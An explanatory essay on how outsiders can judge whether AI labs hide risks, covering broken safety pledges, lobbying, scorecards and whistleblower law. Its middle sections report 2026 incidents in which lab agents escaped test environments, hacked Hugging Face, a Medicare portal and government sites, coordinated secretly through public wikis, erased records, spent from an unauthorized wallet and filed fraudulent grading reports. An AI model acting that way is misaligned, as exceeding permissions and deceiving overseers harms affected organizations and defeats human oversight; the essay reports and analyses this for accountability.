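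A lab can hide what it does with a model more easily than it can hide that the model exists. If Anthropic published a model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians could check the proof, but they could not learn from it what else Anthropic was using the model for, or who was allowed to use it.

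## Which public signs suggest that a lab is putting itself first, and how much do they prove?

Outsiders rarely see what a lab does with its internal models, but they can see it break a promise, rewrite its safety framework or oppose a law. Any of these could mean the lab is putting itself first, but honest labs also do them for ordinary reasons. How much a sign proves therefore depends on how much more likely it is to come from a lab with something to hide than from an honest one.

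### How far one sign should move a suspicion

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of labs are hiding a serious risk, and that 60% of those labs and 30% of honest labs weaken their safety frameworks in a given year. Out of 1,000 labs, 60 of the 100 hiding a risk would weaken their frameworks, as would 270 of the 900 honest ones. Of those 330 labs, 60, or 18%, are hiding a risk. In this example, seeing a lab weaken its framework raises the probability that it is hiding a serious risk from 10% to 18%, but the lab is still probably honest.

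The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a suspicion is true than if it is false. Here it is 60% divided by 30%, or 2. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by the ratio gives odds of 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or 18%. The same ratio would raise a starting suspicion of 30% to 46%, and one of 2% to about 4%.

If three such signs are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, which brings the odds to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. But signs often have a common cause. A lab that rushes a launch to beat a rival may publish its system card late, skip a test it had promised and move safety researchers onto the product, all in the same month. If the three signs always occur together, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability stays at 18%, the same as for one sign. Most real cases probably fall between these two extremes.

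A sign that honest labs almost never show is much stronger evidence. If 20% of labs that are hiding something get caught misreporting a test result, compared with 1% of honest labs, the likelihood ratio is 20, and getting caught raises the probability that a lab is hiding something from 10% to 69%. A clean record is much weaker evidence. It lowers that probability only to about 8%, because most labs that are hiding something don't get caught.

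Critics can also overestimate the risk by counting only the signs they find. Suppose a critic starts with a 10% probability that a lab is hiding something, then checks for ten independent signs, each of which appears at 60% of labs that are hiding something and 30% of honest labs. An honest lab would show three of them on average. Each sign that is present doubles the odds, so counting only those three would raise the estimate to 47%. But each of the seven missing signs multiplies the odds by 40%/70%, or 4/7. All ten together multiply the odds by 2³ × (4/7)⁷, or about 0.16, which lowers the estimate to just under 2%.

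Nobody has a list of labs known to have hidden a serious risk, so any estimate of how much more often such labs show a given sign than honest labs do is a guess. Making the estimate is still useful, because critics have to ask how often honest labs show the same sign and specify what they suspect. For example, openly weakening a safety framework is fairly good evidence of commercial pressure but poor evidence of concealment, because the lab disclosed the change.

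### Six signs and their innocent explanations

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakened safety framework** | The old rule measured the wrong thing, or would have handed the lead to a less careful rival | The internal proposal for the change, and dated test results for the next model |
| **Late or thin system card** | The safety team was short of staff, or the details would have helped attackers | The full test report, and the date on which executives received it |
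| **Missed promise** | The promise was vague, or the lab did the work in another way | The definition the lab used when it made the promise, and its budget |
| **Lobbying at odds with public statements** | The lab supports the aim but thinks the bill is badly drafted | The amendments its lobbyists requested, and its instructions to trade associations |
| **Political spending** | Executives are spending their own money on a cause they believe in | The list of donors, and what the group asks of candidates before backing them |
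| **Falling safety resources** | The lab moved its safety researchers into other teams | Staff and computing power for each project over several years, under one definition of safety |

Most of these records are inside the lab, so outsiders usually have to judge the sign without them, though they can compare labs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that none of nine leading companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model it assessed. Such a trial measures how much a model helps people to do harm. The missing trials leave a serious gap in what the public knows, but they don't help outsiders distinguish a good company from a bad one, because all nine companies lack them. Late disclosure of an incident can be a stronger sign than anything in the table, because the lab knew a particular fact on a particular date.

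### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to look for ways to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (compute is the computing power used to train and run models). Less than a year later, the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

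Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to the promised amount (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, 2024). It got a share of the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely rejected its requests for more. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later found that the team got only around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

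Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on how one reads it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. On the second reading, nobody could prove a breach before 2027. The promise also covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If its total grew tenfold in four years, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2% of the new total.

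OpenAI then described the promise more broadly. In the summer of 2024, five senators sent the company a letter, published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, asking what it was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if it wasn't doing so, what the percentage was. OpenAI replied that it would uphold its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). In a post that NDTV reproduces, Altman described the commitment as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company". That could include fixing the everyday faults of current chatbots, which is useful but isn't what OpenAI had announced in 2023. OpenAI does not seem to have published the actual percentage.

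There are reasonable explanations for closing the team. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI moved its researchers into the wider research organization, where they might have more influence on real models. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote that the company needed rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Lawfare considers whether OpenAI had concluded that it would never build a system smart enough to threaten the world, in which case it might no longer need the team. Any of these could justify spending less on the original project, but none explains why OpenAI kept telling senators that the 20% promise stood.

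There is strong evidence that the team got much less than its members expected, though it is weaker than the number of sources suggests. Kahn's six sources, Leike and The New Yorker's sources may overlap, and they would all have known about the same quarterly budgets. The motive is less clear. One source said the shortage began when the team did, while the others said it grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman. The first account fits a company that made a promise without planning how to keep it, and the second fits one whose priorities changed. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that nearly half of the staff working on the safety of AGI (AI as capable as a person) had left by August 2024, but their departures partly reflect the same dispute, so they are not fully separate evidence.

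OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing the team's quarterly allocations. When nobody can measure whether a lab kept a promise, it is hard for outsiders to catch a lab that broke it, and equally hard for an honest lab to show that it didn't.

### Anthropic's weaker promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required safeguards for each dangerous capability. One such capability was significantly helping someone with a basic technical background to make and use a biological weapon. In December 2025, METR counted this policy among the eight that set conditions for halting development. If a model reached a dangerous capability before the safeguards were in place, Anthropic was supposed to stop development, whatever its rivals were doing.

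Version 3.0 replaced that commitment in early 2026. A Future of Life Institute reviewer described the new position as a "consideration" of pausing that depends on what competitors do. Anthropic's main reason was that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones set the pace, which could leave the world less safe. The company has strengthened other parts of its system. It told the institute that employees now have more channels for reporting policy violations and can ask about possible ones informally. The framework also provides for outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports.

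The argument about rivals has some force, since a rival's release could undo much of the benefit of holding back. But Anthropic had rivals when it made the original promise, so something else must have changed. It may have learned that other labs would not follow its example. Or the promise may have become harder to keep as dangerous capabilities got closer. Either explanation would lead to the same revision, so outsiders can't tell from the revision alone which is right.

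The timing of a policy change might suggest that a lab is putting itself first. In February 2026, Anthropic issued an internal reporting policy to match version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. This timing would be a strong reason for suspicion if Mythos would have triggered a pause under version 2.2. Otherwise it means very little, because a frontier lab nearly always has a better model on the way. To find out, outsiders would need an assessment of Mythos against the old thresholds, with the dates on which the people who rewrote the policy saw the results.

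The other leading labs moved in the same direction. According to the institute's reviewers, OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has effectively voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has backed away from its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative in place. When four competitors weaken the same kind of promise, competition is a more likely cause than each lab separately hiding something. The pattern reflects badly on the industry, but it is little help in judging which of the four is worst.

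Counting broken promises is also of little use for judging labs that never made any. By METR's count, xAI's policy had no condition for halting development, so xAI had no such promise to weaken. The four labs that retreated are also the four the institute ranks highest. An outsider who counted broken promises but ignored how many each lab had made would conclude that the least committed labs were the most reliable.

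A lab's behavior after it weakens a promise is also evidence. Anthropic's training delay in November suggests that it still takes pausing seriously. But a voluntary delay is weaker protection than the old policy, under which pausing was not supposed to depend on whether executives thought it worthwhile at the time.

### Lobbying and political money

A lab's lobbying shows what rules it wants when those rules would bind it. The index collects the main companies' lobbying records. OpenAI has called for global institutions that could slow AI development when needed. In 2024, it opposed California's SB 1047, a bill requiring third-party evaluations and incident reporting, arguing that these requirements would hinder innovation. In 2025, it urged California's governor to align the state's rules with federal and global ones instead of adding its own.

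Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). It has raised more than $125 million since mid-2025 to fight "burdensome regulation", including safety testing before release, and had spent almost $16 million by May 2026. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, says the company does not directly fund any super PACs. Brockman's role is therefore better evidence about him than about OpenAI, although his political aims have some bearing on the company's because he is its president.

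OpenAI has also endorsed Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits of frontier labs. A company that simply opposed oversight would be unlikely to do that. OpenAI may support the bill because it wants one common set of rules and this bill could become the model for them. Less innocently, it may support bills that are likely to pass anyway and fight the ones it can stop. Seeing the amendments its lobbyists requested in private would help outsiders judge which explanation is right.

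Google and Meta belong to a trade association that opposed SB 315. Because the association speaks for many companies, its opposition proves less about Google than a letter from Google would. But a company can also oppose a bill through an association to avoid signing its own name. The institute's reviewers call Google "largely uncooperative on policy" and see a gap between its conduct and the public messages of Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Musk personally supported SB 1047, while his company xAI has taken almost no public positions.

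Anthropic's lobbying matches its public statements better. It endorsed SB 53 and SB 315, opposed a federal effort in 2025 to override state AI laws, and gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favor limits on AI. But support for regulation can also be self-interested, because an industry can shape its own rules to its advantage, which is called regulatory capture. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French lab Mistral, says that some large companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to win rules that would lock out smaller competitors, though Mistral would itself benefit from lighter rules. The accusation looks fairly weak for SB 53, because the law's heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

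General mismatches between a lab's speeches and its lobbying are common and prove little. A contradiction about one specific requirement is stronger evidence. For example, if a lab praises outside audits in public, commissions them voluntarily, and then asks a legislator to delete a bill's audit clause, it becomes much harder to believe that the lab objected only because the bill was badly drafted.

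### What the scorecards measure

Scorecards apply the same criteria to every company, which reduces the problem of critics counting only the signs they find. But a company can earn some points on each of the three main scorecards without making anyone safer.

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing, security and watermarks. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored each company only on what it had published itself by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole group settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Meta scored 67%, and Apple came last with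 13%.

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its word. The average score for protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model, was only 17%, but a company might have good security and prefer not to describe it. Scores can also overstate what a company did. Companies that make no images or audio automatically passed the items on watermarks, and Wang and colleagues gave credit for a helpful step even if other conduct worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through partnerships with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. OpenAI earned the point for advancing safety research, although it closed its Superalignment team during the period covered.

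*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only how much companies disclose. It scored 13 companies on 100 items covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself, and its use and effects. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all in a middle group that averaged 36. Among the six companies included in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last.

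Part of this fall comes from changes to the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers changed the items, made several harder to satisfy and added four companies. Scores also fell because a few companies stopped disclosing facts that they had published before. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, so scores partly reflect how much effort a company puts into the index. A lab could also gain points by describing its energy use and data suppliers without making its models any less dangerous.

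The Future of Life Institute's index comes closest to grading safety itself. Seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to governance, using evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. They graded each company against fixed standards, not against the other companies, and chose how much weight to give each indicator within an area. A company's overall grade is the average of its six area grades.

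Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI at least as capable as humans.

Because the six areas count equally, a lab that raised its grade for information sharing from a D to a B would gain a third of a point overall, enough to turn a C into a C+. It could make part of that improvement by publishing the instructions it gives its chatbot, signing voluntary codes and returning the institute's own survey. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which is the assumption that an investigator who suspects concealment most needs to check.

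OpenAI came first on the White House commitments, second on the institute's index, and near the bottom of the long-standing companies on transparency. These results are compatible because the scorecards measure different things. xAI scores poorly for disclosure on both the transparency index and the institute's index, but this is weaker evidence than the same finding from separate investigations, because both indexes depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The White House study does too, and Wang and colleagues based its method on the transparency index. Two of them worked on both projects.

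### How a lab can manage the signs

A sign loses its value once labs learn to avoid it. In the first example, 60% of hiding labs weakened their framework. If they learned that critics were watching and only 30% did so, the same share as honest labs, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1 and a weakened framework would not be evidence either way. If only 20% did so, a weakened framework would be mild evidence of honesty and would lower the suspicion from 10% to 7%.

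A lab can do all of this without lying. It can promise "robust" safeguards instead of a number, so that nobody can show it fell short. It can publish a long system card on release day and leave out the one test that went badly. It can leave unpopular lobbying to a trade association. It can also relabel product work as safety work, which critics might suspect of any broad definition of the 20%. The institute's reviewers complain that safety frameworks rarely set quantitative thresholds. One reason is that labs are honestly uncertain how to measure danger, but vague thresholds also suit a lab that wants to decide later.

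Outsiders can make the problem worse by punishing companies for being candid. OpenAI was the only company to tell the institute how its outside tests related to internal use, and it admitted that outside testers had finished only after a period of wide internal use. The reviewers were right to criticize this practice, but if the companies that said nothing look better as a result, OpenAI will have a reason to withhold such information next time.

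The most useful signs are actions that would harm a lab with something to hide much more than they would harm an honest one. Spending money alone often doesn't distinguish the two. Anthropic's $20 million donation is about a thousandth of one percent of the company's expected $1.5 trillion valuation, and a dishonest lab of the same size could afford it just as easily. Essays and signatures on open letters cost even less.

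Several other actions are harder to fake:

- **Numerical limits that someone else judges.** A lab could publish the test score at which it will stop and let an outside body decide whether a model has reached it. An honest lab would lose some flexibility. A lab that already expected to cross the limit would lose a product.
- **Prompt publication of bad results.** A lab that reports how often its monitors miss planted errors, before a reporter asks, gives up an advantage that a concealing lab would want to keep.
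- **Support for a binding law while its outcome is in doubt.** Endorsing a bill that is sure to pass costs little. Defending its audit clause against the lab's own trade association costs more.
- **A delay that loses business.** This is expensive for any lab, so it is better evidence that a lab will sacrifice revenue for safety than that it is hiding nothing.
- **Access to internal records.** An outsider who could read the compute budget and the dated test results, and publish without the lab's approval, could settle most of the cases in the table.

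A lab's response to that last offer would be powerful evidence. Suppose that half of honest labs would agree, while the others would refuse for reasons such as security, and that only 5% of labs that are hiding something would take the risk. If a lab agreed, the probability that it is hiding something would fall from 10% to about 1%, a much larger drop than the absence of a scandal produces. If it refused, the probability would rise to 17%, almost as much as if it had weakened its safety framework.

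## When labs kept incidents quiet, how did the facts come out?

Outsiders can judge how late a lab disclosed an incident only if they can work out the dates. In 2026, AI agents from several labs entered other organizations' computer systems during training or testing. Each incident involved up to three delays: the time the lab took to notice, the time it then took to tell those affected, and the time before the public heard.

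### The breach at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On July 16, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

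The agents were OpenAI's. The company had been testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it did not plan to release. The agents got out of the test environment and searched Hugging Face for material that would help them pass. A technical report by OpenAI gives the main dates:

- **May 26.** By this date, agents in earlier training runs had reached the internet without permission. Around the same time, an internal team noticed some of this and saw an agent using an improvised message board.
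- **June 27.** A security alert led responders to the hacking test. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **July 5.** Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed the tests on July 7.
- **July 11–13.** Agents broke into Hugging Face.
- **July 17.** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.
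- **July 20.** While investigating a new alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. It told Hugging Face the same day.
- **July 21.** OpenAI told the public.

OpenAI quickly reported its agents' involvement once it had evidence of it, but it was too slow to act in the two months before. The company concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and says the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to one another. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI believed it had solved the problem in early July.

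The rest came out in stages. In late July, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts of the incident. A day later, eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that the agents had also entered accounts at four other services. The public did not learn until August, from a talk that Fortune (2026) covered, that the trouble had begun in May.

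### A German wiki

On September 4, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They had rebuilt deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), published the same day, explained that the agents were using the wiki to work together on answers to a web research test.

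OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised rules for reporting such behavior, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). This suggests that OpenAI already knew about the wiki, but it doesn't show for how long. Within a week, outside investigators found more than ten other websites the agents had used to communicate. The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), a Reuters report, noted that this behavior did not amount to hacking, which may be why OpenAI did not think it worth announcing.

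### The Medicare portal and US government websites

The Australian incident was more serious. On June 18, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened after the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff read the email the following afternoon. OpenAI sent it twelve weeks after the breach and about four weeks after documenting it.

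The Australian government then took another two weeks to tell the public. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, and government staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach on September 24, Australian time, and criticized OpenAI's response (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Richard Marles, who had met Sam Altman earlier that month as acting prime minister, said Altman had not mentioned it (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*). It is unclear whether Altman knew at the time.

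On September 25, news broke that OpenAI's agents had also taken data from the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack an Education Department website (DiMolfetta (2026), *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*). Outside researchers told the Education Department about the attempt that same day, more than three months after it happened. The department said it had seen no effect on its services. OpenAI said it had contacted dozens of affected organizations, according to a Ukrainian report (Сизов (2026), *Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних, щоб знайти маловідомі факти*).

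### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's July announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. It found three incidents, involving six of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs, in which Claude had gained access to real organizations' systems. The earliest was in April (Willison, 2026). Anthropic published the results on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. It said the test environment had been left connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access.

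In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that its search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in tests built by the same partner, and Anthropic says it has notified everyone affected, as Stan reports.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported a fifth case on August 4. It said Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* points out that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The institute began investigating after it noticed suspicious traffic leaving its test environment, according to Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*.

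Much less is clear about Meta. OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an AI-generated summary from August 23, names models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic but does not explain what Meta's models did or when Meta found out. Google's absence from the summary is weak evidence that it contained its agents better, because a lab that had searched or reported less would also be absent.

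| Incident | Happened | Lab knew | Those affected knew | Public knew | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hugging Face** (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | July 20, with warning signs from May | By July 16; OpenAI's role on July 20 | July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| **German wiki** (OpenAI) | May 24–June 22 | Unclear, apparently before September 4 | Unclear | September 4 | Outside researchers |
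| **Medicare portal** (OpenAI) | June 18 | By August 12 | September 11 | September 24 | Australian government |
| **US government websites** (OpenAI) | June 17 for the Education Department | Unclear | By September 25 for the Education Department | September 25 | OpenAI and outside researchers |
| **First three incidents** (Anthropic) | April onward | Late July | Unclear | July 30 | Anthropic |
| **Fourth incident** (Anthropic) | January | August | Unclear | August or later | Anthropic |
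| **UK institute's test** (Anthropic's model) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | August 4 | UK AI Security Institute |
| **Meta's incident** | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By August 23 | Unclear |

### How outsiders found the traces

The wiki report prompted Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies how AI systems behave, to look for more. It searched the records of urlquery.net, a security service that visits any web address a user submits and can publish a record of what it finds. Agents had been using the service to reach pages they could not open directly, so many of their requests were public.

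*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, September 23, 2026) reported tens of thousands of requests that apparently came from agents, many of them for obscure statistics such as Thai drug enforcement figures. The targets overlapped with those of the agents on the German wiki, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. Activity on urlquery.net and the wiki also collapsed on the same day. Some of the requests were attempts to hack three providers of public data: the University of New Mexico's digital library, a statistics site called Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to OpenAI. They traced this kind of activity back to March 6 with some confidence, and to November 2025 with less confidence.

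Transluce also released its data, and other people used it. *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* (Rowan H-J, 2026) examined about 16,500 scans of a United Nations trade site. Forty minutes after one scan, someone created a wiki page listing the exact addresses scanned. Of the 54 internet addresses behind that page and related activity, 45 had also edited the German wiki. This overlap is much better evidence than a similar style of working, because it is too large to be a likely coincidence. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Asymmetric Security, a forensics company, identified 55 targeted sites within days of starting. Most of the data the agents collected from those sites was public.

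*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the Transluce team, also used a Portuguese web archive. On June 17, agents made more than 200,000 requests to the Education Department's site, and over 10,000 carried a label beginning with "oai". Anyone could add such a label, so it proves little by itself. But nearly all the labeled requests were for the figures needed to answer one question in a public AI benchmark, about school counselors and bullying in four states. These requests seem much more likely to have come from a model taking the benchmark than from a hacker imitating a model.

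### What public records cannot reach

The three attempts that Transluce identified do not include the successful break-in at Medicare. The researchers saw failed attempts on another Australian health site in the same week, and warned that they could not rule out successful attempts made through private scans or other routes. Asymmetric found signs that agents had erased some records of what they did.

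It is also hard to identify who ran an agent. Cable and colleagues did not confidently attribute an attempt on Canada's national archive to OpenAI, although the methods were similar. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists later discoveries, including attempts by Grok 4.5 and models from two Chinese developers to get around website restrictions during benchmark runs. Customers can run benchmarks too, so a model's name does not establish that its developer was responsible.

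Public records show what agents did on the internet but not what anyone at the lab knew. The decision on June 27 to let the hacking test continue came out in OpenAI's own report, and no web archive could have revealed it. The August 12 date for Medicare came from Australian government documents, which the minister released because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them.

### OpenAI's 19 published cases

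OpenAI published its promised rules in September, along with six reports of misbehavior during training or evaluation. The rules cover unauthorized actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. By October 16, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The four newest reports concerned events in June, three of which OpenAI did not learn about until August or September.

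Some reports contain details that outsiders could not have found. In one case, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". In another, a model that OpenAI uses to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports on what it had found. The second incident happened on October 6 and was public within ten days, which suggests that reporting has become faster. However, one quick report is weak evidence of a trend.

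The reports are still hard to check. One describes an agent that got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. It does not name the website, so researchers cannot compare OpenAI's account with public records as they did for the wiki. OpenAI may have left the name out to protect the site, or because the agency asked it to.

### Dishonest or disorganized?

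According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it delayed reporting the Australian breach because it meant to finish investigating before it reported in full. It accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner. It had been reviewing billions of agent runs, which helps explain why it didn't find the breach until August. But neither the size of the review nor the wish to finish investigating accounts well for the four weeks that followed. Services Australia did not need a full report to start fixing its portal, and its staff were working on the fix within four days of receiving a five-paragraph email.

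Security is a good reason to delay a public announcement, because attackers could exploit a flaw before anyone fixes it. But it is also a reason to tell the system's owner immediately. In July, OpenAI reported a flaw in its internal server software to the software's maker a day after discovering that agents had taken over the server.

The time a lab takes to notice an incident is mostly evidence of how competent it is. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May, June and early July without connecting them, and Anthropic overlooked its January incident for about seven months. An honest lab with poor monitoring could easily do the same, so these delays are very weak evidence of concealment. However, a lab that would rather not know what its agents are doing can choose to spend little on monitoring and later say truthfully that it didn't know.

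The time between learning of an incident and reporting it is better evidence of honesty. OpenAI took a day to report the Hugging Face incident and about four weeks to report the Medicare one. It had not publicly disclosed the wiki incident before outside researchers did, so the least harmful of these incidents hurts its reputation for openness the most. In OpenAI's defense, it had not yet published any rules for reporting behavior that fell short of hacking, and it confirmed its role within a day.

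None of these dates shows that OpenAI lied about an incident. It would help to know when the company learned about the wiki. If it knew in early August, when its executives publicly explained how its agents had passed messages to one another before the Hugging Face breach, the executives left out a closely related case. If it found out later, it was silent for a month at most.

### Labs that search more will look worse

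Anthropic found misbehavior in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If a rival's agents misbehaved at the same rate but it reviewed only 10,000 runs, it would have about a 65% chance of finding nothing, assuming the runs were independent. It could then truthfully announce that it knew of no incidents, as could a lab that reviewed no runs at all.

Totals from different labs are not comparable. Anthropic's four incidents all involve unauthorized access to real outside systems. OpenAI's 19 cases also include agents that concealed mistakes or made up data, which Anthropic's count would leave out. Outsiders who used these totals to conclude that OpenAI's agents were about five times as dangerous would be penalizing OpenAI for using a broader definition.

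Labs are more fairly judged by how many incidents they found before anyone else did, how many runs they searched, and how soon they told the people affected. By that standard, Anthropic was fairly open about its four incidents, although it began searching only after OpenAI's embarrassment. The incidents still reflect badly on Anthropic's control of its tests. OpenAI deserves similar credit for the cases it found and published itself, but not for the wiki.

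## Can employees warn the public?

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees reportedly warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) bases this account on a letter that twenty House Democrats sent to Sam Altman on October 29, which cites The New York Times. OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings in August, when it answered an earlier letter from Greg Casar, the congressman who led the group.

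If this account is accurate, employees saw the problem before any outsider did. That is to be expected, because employees read the test results and logs and know which objections a manager dismissed.

An employee who warns the public can lose a lot of money. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning would cost the employee $2 million in lost pay and shares, and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a disaster that would cost society $100 billion. The expected benefit is $100 million, fifty times the cost, but the employee bears the whole cost and gets almost none of the benefit. Without legal protection, employees will keep many worthwhile warnings to themselves.

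### A grave danger can be legal

American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Most whistleblower laws protect only people who report lawbreaking. An employee who believes that a model could help someone build a biological weapon may have no violation to report, because training such a model can be legal.

Whistleblowers' legal protection depends on who employs them, what they report and which state's law applies, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Laws for private employees mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud. Most states, with the exception of New York, protect only reports of legal violations.

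The fraud laws do cover some AI cases. Sarbanes-Oxley, which Congress passed after Enron collapsed, protects employees of listed companies who report that the company has deceived its shareholders. Anthropic listed in November, so its staff would probably be protected if they reported that the company had misled investors about a model's risks. But if Anthropic had described a dangerous model accurately, Sarbanes-Oxley would not help an employee who thought the company should stop using it.

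### Nearly $2 million for a signature

In 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Unlike a confidentiality agreement, such a promise forbids even criticism based entirely on public facts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million by refusing to sign the agreement. OpenAI backed down after the press reported the agreement's terms. Altman said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but the threat alone could have kept people quiet. Nobody knows how many former employees stayed silent to keep their shares.

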